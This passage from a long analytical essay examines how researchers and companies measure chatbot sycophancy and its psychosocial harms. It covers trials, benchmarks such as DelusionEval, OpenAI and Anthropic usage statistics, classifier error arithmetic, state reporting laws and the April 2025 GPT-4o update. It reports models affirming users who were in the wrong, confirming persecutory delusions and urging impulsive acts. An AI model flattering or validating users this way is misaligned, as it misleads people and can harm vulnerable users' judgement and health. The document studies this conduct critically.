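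*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on these outcomes. It is a revision of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), which reported some effects of voice and topic that readers may still see quoted.

The trial's better-known finding is that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. The researchers did not randomise how long participants spent with the chatbot, though people often cite this finding as a result of a randomised trial. Lonely participants may have used it more because they had more free time. Dohnány and colleagues write that in this trial and a related study, a subset of the most isolated participants accounted for the link between heavy use and bad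 outcomes. The correlation could therefore have the same explanations as the one in the depression survey.

The randomised results also do not measure the effect of sycophancy, because no group received a version designed to agree more or less with its users. Every group used a chatbot, so the results cannot show whether having one is better or worse than having none. The null result is evidence about the effects of voice and topic over four weeks, not about whether flattery is harmful.

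### How researchers measure sycophancy

Evidence about a model's behaviour has to start with its replies, and an evaluator must first decide which replies count as sycophantic. Early tests counted agreement with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Cheng, Lee and colleagues argue in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that these tests miss much of the problem. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the model replies that she did what was right for her, it flatters her while disagreeing with her. They call this social sycophancy, which means affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image.

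ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social sycophancy, tests for a less obvious form. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes it as testing whether a model fails to challenge how a user frames a situation when asking for advice. For example, if a man asked how to stop his sister from overreacting to his jokes, a list of calming phrases would contain no praise, but it would still be based on his assumption that she is overreacting.

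In their own study, Cheng and colleagues use a narrower measure, the action endorsement rate. It is the share of replies that affirm what the user did, counting only replies that explicitly affirm or reject it. They tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster in 51% of cases on average. The forum has its own norms, but the researchers report that the result held when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead.

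The measure leaves out replies that take no side, which matters for the paper's most alarming test. That test used 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a side. A typical model gave an explicit verdict in only about 1,400 replies, so it endorsed roughly one act in ten and gave no verdict on most of the rest. That is still a bad record, especially since users may take silence about a forged signature as approval.

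Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) studied more dangerous conversations in *DelusionEval*, starting with logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, that contained the behaviours they wanted to test. They gave each model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and asked it for the next reply. They never fed a new reply into later turns, so every model responded to the same history. GPT-5.1 scored the replies for 16 behaviours, five of them sycophantic, such as telling users their ideas have grand significance. The scoring method had agreed with human annotators about 78% of the time.

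Sycophancy rates ranged from 9.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, to 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 62.2% in the original logs. Most of that drop could come from how Moore and colleagues chose the histories. They picked stretches where the chatbot behaved badly, and a model that behaves badly in some of its replies will usually do better on a second try. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but when they ran it again on the same histories, its rate was only 35.5%. That makes 35.5% the better baseline for newer models. GPT-5.4, at about 21%, is still an improvement on it.

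A model with low sycophancy was not necessarily safe. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest sycophancy rate, but it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5.0% of the conversations that called for it. GPT-5.4 was twice as sycophantic but discouraged such harm 63.2% of the time. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a conversation history 100 messages longer, its delusion-related behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points, with no clear change in sycophancy. A regulator who banned only sycophancy could therefore leave other dangerous behaviour unaddressed.

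### Trials that randomise sycophancy

These scores describe replies, not their effects on people. Cheng and colleagues tested the effects in three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and then read one reply. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Chance decided whether the replies endorsed or disapproved of what the participant had done. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

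| | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Random assignment rules out the possibility that self-righteous people chose a more agreeable chatbot. Both groups in each experiment also did similar things for a similar length of time, so lost sleep or less time with other people cannot explain the difference. Neither a warm tone nor telling participants that a human had written the reply significantly changed these ratings. The effect also appeared in participants' letters to the other person in the conflict, in which 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

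One weakness is that the study had no neutral comparison group, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. So the difference might arise because flattery makes people stubborn, because criticism makes them contrite, or both. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants who received sycophantic replies may also have been right to feel more confident, and some of the others may have apologised when they had done nothing wrong.

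Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to a sycophantic model. This makes it harder to separate the effects of sycophancy from those of lost sleep. If flattery keeps someone talking until four in the morning, the lost sleep is part of the harm from flattery. A researcher who compared only people with equal hours of use would leave out that harm and underestimate the effect of sycophancy.

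Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer trial that included a neutral group. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. Over three weeks, participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that agreement could cause some harm.

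By the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 0.20. This means that a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Participants usually preferred friends and family to the chatbot for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group (d = 0.19). The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

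Of the trial's four primary outcomes, only the preference for advice clearly changed. Sycophancy had no significant effect on how well participants felt other people understood them, their intellectual humility or whether they rated themselves above the average person. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure that the researchers had registered in advance. The three chatbots did not differ in their effect on participants' emotional well-being, the outcome closest to what the depression survey measured.

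The earlier trials had no neutral group, but a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues did. Among 1,099 people who each discussed a conflict once with a chatbot, those given a sycophantic one did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those given a neutral one. This does not contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding about people's belief that they were right, because blame is a different measure. But it suggests that some of the large differences in their experiments may have come from the disapproving replies that the comparison group received.

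Experiments provide good evidence that sycophancy can change how people judge a quarrel and whom they want to ask for advice. There is no comparable evidence for delusions or suicide, and trials like these could hardly provide it. At the pooled rate of 26.6 new cases of psychosis per 100,000 adults a year, 1,364 people would have about 0.02 new cases in three weeks. Researchers would have to run the trial nearly 50 times to expect one case. The samples were also drawn from the general public, so few participants are likely to have been as vulnerable as the people in case reports. Ibrahim and colleagues found no larger effect among people with weaker social ties, but having weak social ties is very different from developing psychosis.

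Some of these limits are deliberate. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid upsetting participants, as they explain in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the preprint of the first trials. No ethics board should let researchers assign someone with emerging paranoia to a chatbot that agrees he is under surveillance. Such trials can therefore safely measure only mild outcomes in healthy people, and we can infer little about severe harm elsewhere from its absence in them. We also cannot estimate severe harm by scaling up their results, because becoming slower to apologise is not a step towards psychosis.

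### Rewriting a single reply

Simulated users avoid the ethical problem. In a second part of their audit, Weilnhammer and colleagues identified the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern. They made two copies of the conversation up to that point, keeping the reply in one and replacing it with a calmer version in the other. The same chatbot and simulated user then continued both copies. Across 482 of these branched conversations, the chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the calmer version. The difference averaged about 0.4 points over the following five turns and showed no significant sign of fading.

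Keeping an unaltered copy solves the problem that made newer models look so good compared with the original logs in DelusionEval. A chatbot that has just scored 7 would probably do better on its next reply anyway, but this would happen in both copies, so the difference between them comes from the rewritten reply. However, the judge could read the earlier conversation, including the rewritten message, and may have given later replies better scores because of it.

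The experiment doesn't isolate sycophancy, because a calmer reply can flatter less, warn more and refuse a risky request together. Across the whole audit, sycophancy tended to rise and fall with the reinforcement of false beliefs and help with risky actions. The experiment also doesn't show harm to a person, only that one reply affects later replies when a language model plays the user. Clinicians found most of the conversations plausible, but a simulated patient can't lose sleep, call a friend halfway through or be admitted to hospital.

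Weilnhammer and colleagues also rewrote the user's message just before the concerning reply, and a calmer message led to a less concerning reply. A chatbot's behaviour therefore depends partly on who is talking to it. Across the audit, the same chatbots behaved better with simulated users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder than with those prone to psychosis or mania, and better still with healthy ones.

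### Chat logs joined to health records

The trials connect sycophancy to mild changes in people, and the audits connect dangerous situations to bad replies. To connect bad replies to illness, researchers need chat logs and health records for the same people. The Danish and Tennessee searches had health records but relied on what clinicians wrote about chatbots. DelusionEval had chat logs but no health records. Pierre and colleagues had both, but only for one patient, the woman who believed she could reach her dead brother.

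Her doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, have planned a larger study with Stanford University. According to López González, the researchers will compare the chat logs of people with mental illness to their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Sarma, one of the investigators, says that heavy use could be a symptom of psychosis, could cause it, or could hasten or worsen an illness that was already developing. He hopes to find signs in the logs that a person is in crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or, for children, to alert parents.

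Joined records would let researchers test most of the predictions in the table of explanations. Message times would show when someone stopped sleeping. Clinical notes could show whether symptoms came before heavy use, and the replies would show whether the chatbot had flattered the patient or given false information. But patients' logs, like those people send to the Human Line Project, cannot show how often the same replies leave users unharmed.

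A study of ordinary users could test whether sycophantic replies raise the risk of psychosis, but it would have to be very large. If people who received many such replies had twice the risk of people who received few, and the background rate was 26.6 per 100,000, researchers would need to follow about 88,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only chatbot companies have logs on that scale, and they would need permission to link the logs to medical records.

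Even then, the two groups would differ in more than the replies they received. A man whose paranoia is growing will write more paranoid messages, and these can draw more agreement from the chatbot. His log would contain more sycophancy and he would have a higher chance of psychosis, even if the replies had no effect on him. This is the same problem as distressed people seeking out chatbots, but at the level of single messages. To avoid it, researchers would have to compare people whose chatbots differed in sycophancy for reasons unrelated to the users.

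## Company counts of troubled conversations

Companies' counts of their own chats can cover what the model said, which no usage statistic does. Software sorts the conversations into categories, such as "the user shows signs of mania" or "the reply flattered the user", so a count's coverage depends on whether the software classifies the user's messages or the model's replies.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

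The best-known totals come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published on 27 October 2025:

| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
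| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users fall into more than one category, so adding the shares together would overcount troubled users. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates and warns that future measurements may not be comparable, because its definitions and tools will change.

No newer percentages seem to have appeared by late 2026. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new estimate of how many are in trouble. If the October percentages still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million signs of suicidal planning. There is also no good earlier figure to compare with. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first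 looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search chats for self-harm or psychological distress.

### The user's condition and the model's reply

OpenAI's percentages describe the condition users are in. A man who has barely slept for a week and asks ChatGPT to help him register forty companies would count towards the 0.07% whether ChatGPT encouraged him or urged him to see a doctor. He would count even if he had never used ChatGPT before that day.

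Ranking chatbots by this measure could therefore make the worst one look safest. Suppose one chatbot answers distressed people so well that clinics recommend it, and 0.2% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Another flatters everyone and makes some of its users ill, but it would look safer, with a share of only 0.03%, because most people use it for programming.

OpenAI's announcement also covers replies, but for ordinary use it gives only relative changes. The company estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in challenging mental health conversations by 65% compared with the August version. That could be a fall from 40% of replies to 14%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can calculate how many of the users in the 0.07% received an undesirable reply. A later OpenAI post on GPT-5.5 Instant likewise reports a 39%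 improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases.

The company does publish absolute scores from its tests. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 92% of the time and the previous version 27%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, because the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled poorly. The 8% failure rate therefore cannot be applied to 630,000 users to estimate 50,000 dangerous conversations a week.

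### Comparisons with population rates

OpenAI's share of 0.07% can look alarming or reassuring, depending on the comparison. It equals 70 per 100,000 in a week, about 137 times the pooled rate of new cases of psychosis, which is 26.6 per 100,000 adults a year, or about 0.5 per 100,000 a week. But it is less than a tenth of the share of people worldwide who have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, which is 0.8%, or about 64 million people.

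Neither comparison shows anything about ChatGPT. The incidence studies counted people once, when their illness began, while OpenAI counts anyone who shows signs during the week, including people who have been ill for twenty years. The 64 million include people whose illness is under control and people who would never mention it to a chatbot. A fair comparison would need the share of people of the same ages and in the same countries who would express such signs in writing in a given week without a chatbot, which nobody has measured.

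A weekly share also doesn't determine the yearly one. The share over a year could range from 0.07%, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%), if different people did each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by counting the distinct users it identifies over twelve months.

### Classifier errors

Software that searches for something rare raises mostly false alarms unless it almost never makes a mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 0.05% of users are true cases, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99.9%. Among a million users:

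- 500 are true cases, and the software flags 450 of them.
- 999,500 are not, and the software flags 0.1% of them, or about 1,000.

The software flags about 1,450 people, or 0.145% of users, which is nearly three times the true share. Only 450 of the 1,450, or 31%, are true cases. In general,

flagged share = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity)

where p is the true share. Because p is tiny, the second term can easily outweigh the first. The table keeps the true share at 0.05% and sensitivity at 90%, and changes only the specificity:

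| Specificity | Flagged share of users | True cases among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.055% | 82% |
| 99.95% | 0.095% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 0.145% | 31% |
| 99.8% | 0.245% | 18% |
| 99.5% | 0.545% | 8% |

A specificity of 99.5% would be excellent for most purposes, but here it makes the headline figure eleven times the true rate. Sensitivity matters much less. With specificity at 99.9%, if the software caught only 45% of true cases instead of 90%, the flagged share would fall from 0.145% to 0.122%.

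Flagging errors also distort trends. If the number of true cases doubled, the flagged share would rise from 0.145% to 0.190%, an increase of only 31%. If a software change lowered specificity from 99.9% to 99.85%, the share would rise to 0.195% even if no one's health had changed.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that catching a useful proportion of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives. It doesn't publish the sensitivity or specificity behind its percentages. If 0.07% is the proportion of users its software flagged, specificity must be at least 99.93%, because at any lower specificity false positives alone would exceed 0.07% of users. But OpenAI may already have corrected its estimates for such errors.

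The correction is simple when both error rates are known:

true share = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.145% − 0.1%) / 0.899 = 0.05%, the correct rate. But an analyst who believed specificity was 99.95% would get 0.11%, and one who believed it was 99.87% would get 0.017%. A difference of 0.08 percentage points in the assumed specificity changes the estimate by a factor of six.

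It is easier to have people check a sample of the flagged users. If reviewers read the chats of 1,000 of them and confirmed 310, the company could multiply 31% by 0.145% and report that the software correctly flagged 0.045% of all users. This corrects the estimate for false alarms but not for missed cases. In the example, 50 of the nearly one million unflagged users are missed cases, so reviewers would have to check about 20,000 unflagged users to expect to find one.

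### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Anthropic has published counts that depend partly on what Claude said. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". This means that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or that the user handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure.

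About 1,140 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for reality distortion, which includes confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. The other two kinds were rarer. Claude most often distorted users' views of reality through sycophantic validation. In one group of conversations, users cited ordinary events, such as technical glitches, as proof that someone was persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

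This 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things, so one does not replicate the other. OpenAI counts users over a week, based on the users' own condition, while Sharma and colleagues count conversations and take the chatbot's replies into account. If each user had 20 conversations a week and the severe ones were scattered at random, 1.5% of users would have at least one. If a few users had most of the severe conversations, that share would be much lower.

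The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. This is weak support for the severe rate, because a moderate conversation rated as severe would still be within one level. Sharma and colleagues grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, which suggests that about 6,000 were moderate. If the model had wrongly rated another 600 moderate conversations as severe, a tenth of that number, those errors would make up more than half of the severe total. The first screening missed about one relevant conversation in ten, which lowers the estimate. Sharma and colleagues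 say their rates are not precise.

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it drafted, and often regretted it. The researchers think these are probably underestimates, because people who regret a decision may never return to tell Claude. But false alarms could inflate such small shares, and some of these users might have reached the same beliefs without Claude. In the most common pattern, users actively sought confirmation and built on it.

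### How users rated the conversations

A company can't find all harmful conversations by looking for bad ratings, because users won't mark down a distortion they haven't noticed. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average only when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements in ways that often led to regret.

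Few conversations receive a rating, and the people who rate them may not be typical users. A thumbs up also covers the whole conversation, so it doesn't show that the user liked the worst reply or would have disliked a more careful one. The ratings also don't prove that training on human preferences makes the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't substantially change the proportion that were disempowering.

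Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the new models, because it continued over several months and the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, as models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have left feedback about failed spreadsheets, so that a larger share came from people with personal troubles.

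### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy directly. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, leaving about 639,000. Of these, 37,657 were from people asking what to do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Another Claude model judged whether the replies showed a willingness to disagree, kept to the same position under pressure, gave only deserved praise and were frank.

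It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Relationship conversations made up 12% of guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

The same result could be reported as 0.5%, because 9% of 37,657 conversations is about 3,400 of the 639,000. The 9% figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to ask Claude about a divorce. The 0.5% figure also leaves out any sycophancy in the other 600,000 conversations, which the study did not grade for it.

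Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. (Users pushed back in about one conversation in six, so these figures imply an overall rate above 10%, which doesn't quite match the overall rate given.) As in the simulated conversations that Weilnhammer and colleagues studied, the model's behaviour depended partly on the user's. A rise in the rate could therefore mean that users were pushing back more often.

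In this study, Anthropic did not report how users rated the sycophantic replies. It says transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

### Privacy thresholds

To protect users, Sharma and colleagues used Clio, which groups similar conversations and summarizes each group so researchers can study patterns without publishing anyone's words. Privacy rules for such tools often set a minimum group size, because a description of three people's conversations might identify one of them.

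Suppose the minimum group size is 25 conversations, and a chatbot gives dangerous advice about stopping epilepsy drugs in one conversation in 100,000. A sample of 1.5 million would contain about 15 such conversations, so the rule would suppress the group. If the chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, it would give that advice 1,000 times a day.

Rare harms can disappear even without a minimum. The 7,200 conversations about distorted reality formed 132 groups, an average of 55 each. If only five involved epilepsy drugs, the software would probably put them in a larger group about medical advice, and the summary might not mention epilepsy.

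These conversations would still count towards the total if a classifier had already rated them as severe. The privacy rule would hide only what kind of harm they contained. But if the classifier had no category for dangerous medical advice, they would be missing from both the total and the groupings where researchers might have noticed the gap.

More detailed reporting makes suppression more likely. Sixty conversations would exceed a minimum of 25, but if a company divided them by four model versions and three age groups, the twelve resulting groups would average five each. Companies could combine several months of data, or publish "fewer than 25" instead of leaving a group out. They could also let an outside auditor, bound by confidentiality, examine the small groups.

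### What would support a claim about harm

A count of troubled users needs to be paired with the rate of bad replies for each model version. Suppose that 5,000 users of an old version show signs of mania in a week, and 20% of them receive a reply that encourages the mania. A year later, the product has grown, and 10,000 users of the new version show signs of mania in a week, but only 7% receive such a reply. The number of troubled users has doubled, while the number who received an encouraging reply has fallen from 1,000 to 700. If the company published only the number of troubled users, the model would appear to have gotten worse.

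Companies already have much of what they need to calculate such rates. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to find model failures across millions of conversations, including failures users did not seem to notice. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. But this comparison comes from a stress test in which the models continued real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic. It does not show how often either model is sycophantic in ordinary use. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from its new training data.

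An outside audit would matter because the company otherwise chooses the definitions, builds the classifier and decides which results to publish. In both Anthropic studies, Claude models graded Claude's conversations. Auditors would need to draw their own random sample, including conversations the classifier had not flagged, and grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them. They would still disagree on some cases, as did the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI, who agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

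Even an audited rate of bad replies doesn't show what happened to the users, so the company would have to follow some of them up with their consent. This is more practical for users who already show signs of illness than for the general public, because serious outcomes are more common among them. If 4% of such users went to hospital within a month with the better model version and 5% with the worse one, a study would need about 6,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could recruit from the hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users who may show such signs every week.

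Classifier errors would raise the number of people needed. If only 31% of the people in each group were true cases, and the rest hardly ever went to hospital for this reason, the difference would shrink from 1 percentage point to 0.31. The study would then need about 22,000 people in each group. The groups would also have to be using different model versions for reasons unrelated to their health.

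### Counts that the law will require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. They must give the number of times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports. Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in 2026, which Gluck (2026) compares in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*:

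| | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies count | Crisis referrals in the previous calendar year | Crisis referrals in the previous calendar year | Crisis referrals in the previous calendar year |
| Where the count appears | State office's website | Public website, by 31 December each year | Company's website and app |
| When the duty begins | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
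| What calls for a referral | Suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | Suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders |

Gluck notes that the California and Washington definitions could include general-purpose assistants that can sustain a relationship with a user, as well as products sold as companions. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, though some of these laws may not require companies to count troubled conversations.

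A referral count records what the product does, but a high count can reflect either more distress or better detection. Suppose that users of two chatbots each express suicidal thoughts 10,000 times in a year. The first chatbot makes a referral in 9,000 of those cases and another 20,000 by mistake, so its company reports 29,000. The second makes only 2,000 referrals and misses the other 8,000 cases, yet its total is less than a tenth of the first one's. A referral would also count the same if the chatbot showed the hotline number and then went on encouraging the user's despair.

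The California law allows the report to include only the listed items, which do not include the number of users, so nobody could calculate a rate from the report alone. The report also counts referrals rather than people, so one person in crisis might account for thirty referrals.

An earlier version of the bill would have produced more relevant data. According to a California State Assembly analysis, companies would have had to report how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot prompted them. The bill would also have required regular third-party audits. The second figure would have described the model's behaviour, but the final law requires neither that figure nor the audits.

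Once the reports appear, differences between the states' counts may partly reflect differences in their laws. Washington's law covers eating disorders and California's does not mention them, so the same chatbot could make more referrals per user in Washington even if people there were no more distressed and it replied to them in the same way.

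## Model updates and outages as natural experiments

To find out whether a chatbot's replies harm people, researchers need to compare users who receive different replies for reasons unrelated to their health. Companies make this possible whenever they change a model for everyone at once. For example, when ChatGPT started flattering users more in the week of 24 April 2025, neither people who were becoming manic nor people who were well had chosen the change. Such a change is a natural experiment, which means that it is unrelated to people's prior risk even though researchers did not assign it.

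An update makes the inference from groups to individuals safer because nearly everyone who uses the product goes from unexposed to exposed. If nobody in a group is exposed in one period and a share q is exposed in the next period of equal length, the magnification factor is 2/q − 1. Among users of the updated product, q is close to 1, so the factor is close to 1 and grouping adds almost no confounding. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, about 6% of the world's population, so the factor for the whole world would be about 32. Researchers should therefore look for an update's effects among the product's users and not in national totals.

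Model updates also make it safer to attribute harm to a chatbot's behaviour rather than to its use in general, because people keep using the same product for much the same purposes while its replies change. Outages and bans, like trials in which people give up AI, remove access altogether, so they can show at most whether use was harmful.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had recognised a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring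 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The cause was the model's training, in which OpenAI scores replies with several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

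The checks before launch gave little warning. Results were generally good both in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, and in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It weighed the good results against the testers' unease and launched the update.

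The A/B test is the most instructive of these failures. Companies normally assign users to the two versions at random, which would have ruled out the confounding that spoils maps and surveys. Users probably did like the new version, as the test indicated. But the test measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and a flattering model can do well on all of these while serving people badly. Participants in the trials by Cheng and colleagues also rated sycophantic replies higher. The update would have looked like an improvement to anyone who saw only OpenAI's totals.

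Aggregate signals were of some use, since user feedback after the launch helped change OpenAI's mind. The company does not say whether the decisive feedback was ratings or written complaints. Neither of its accounts includes the rate of sycophantic replies for either version or describes how users fared. The case is therefore strong evidence of a model-level failure, but it does not show whether anyone became ill.

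### Interrupted time series

The simplest way to look for an effect on users is an interrupted time series. Researchers measure an outcome repeatedly before a change, project the outcome's trend forward, and compare the projection with what happened. Severe illness is too rare to show an effect over a few days, so they might instead track the share of ChatGPT users who are active between 2 and 5 a.m., a rough sign of lost sleep.

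The update was fully in place mainly over a weekend, when people stay up later, so the researchers have to compare it with other weekends. They should leave out the previous one, which was Easter. Suppose that before Easter the share rose by 0.05 percentage points each weekend and had reached 4.45% by 12–13 April. The trend predicts 4.55% for 26–27 April, but the actual figure is 4.85%. In the usual notation,

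Y_t = a + b · t + c · U_t

where Y_t is the share active at night on weekend t, a is the starting level, b is the trend of 0.05 points per weekend, and U_t is 1 while the update is in place and 0 otherwise. The estimated effect, c, is 0.30 points. Comparing the two weekends without allowing for the trend would have given 0.40.

The method assumes that the trend would have continued without the update. If students were staying up to prepare for exams that weekend, the researchers would wrongly attribute the effect of the exams to the update. The withdrawal of the update offers a partial check. If night-time use fell back to the predicted 4.60% on the first weekend in May, any other cause would have to have started and stopped on the same dates as the update. The update could still have caused harm without a return to the trend, because someone who becomes psychotic during an update will not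 recover just because the company withdraws it.

The launch is also better evidence than the withdrawal. OpenAI chose the launch date without knowing how users would fare in the following days, but withdrew the update because of what it saw. If a company withdraws an update when complaints or signs of distress peak, and part of that peak is chance, the figures will improve afterwards even if the withdrawal has no effect.

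### Difference-in-differences

Researchers can allow for exams and other shared events by adding a comparison group. Suppose that over the same two weekends, 12–13 April and 26–27 April, night-time activity among users of a rival chatbot rose from 3.00% to 3.20%. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts their change from the change among ChatGPT users:

(4.85 − 4.45) − (3.20 − 3.00) = 0.20 points

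Lasting differences between the two groups of users cancel out, as does anything that affects both equally. The remaining difference is the effect of the update, provided the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, an assumption known as parallel trends.

"The same amount" could mean the same number of points or the same proportion. The rival's share rose by 0.20 points, which is a fifteenth of its starting level. If exams raise night-time use by a fifteenth everywhere, ChatGPT's share would have reached 4.75% without the update, and the update's effect is only 0.10 points. The data cannot show which calculation is right. The two would agree if both groups had started at 4.45%. In *thefacebook and mental health trends*, Eckles (2023) makes the general point that comparison groups that already differ in the outcome may not change in parallel. An estimated effect no larger than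 the initial gap between the groups deserves caution. Here the initial gap is 1.45 points, about seven times the original estimate of 0.20 points.

### The 185 reported cases

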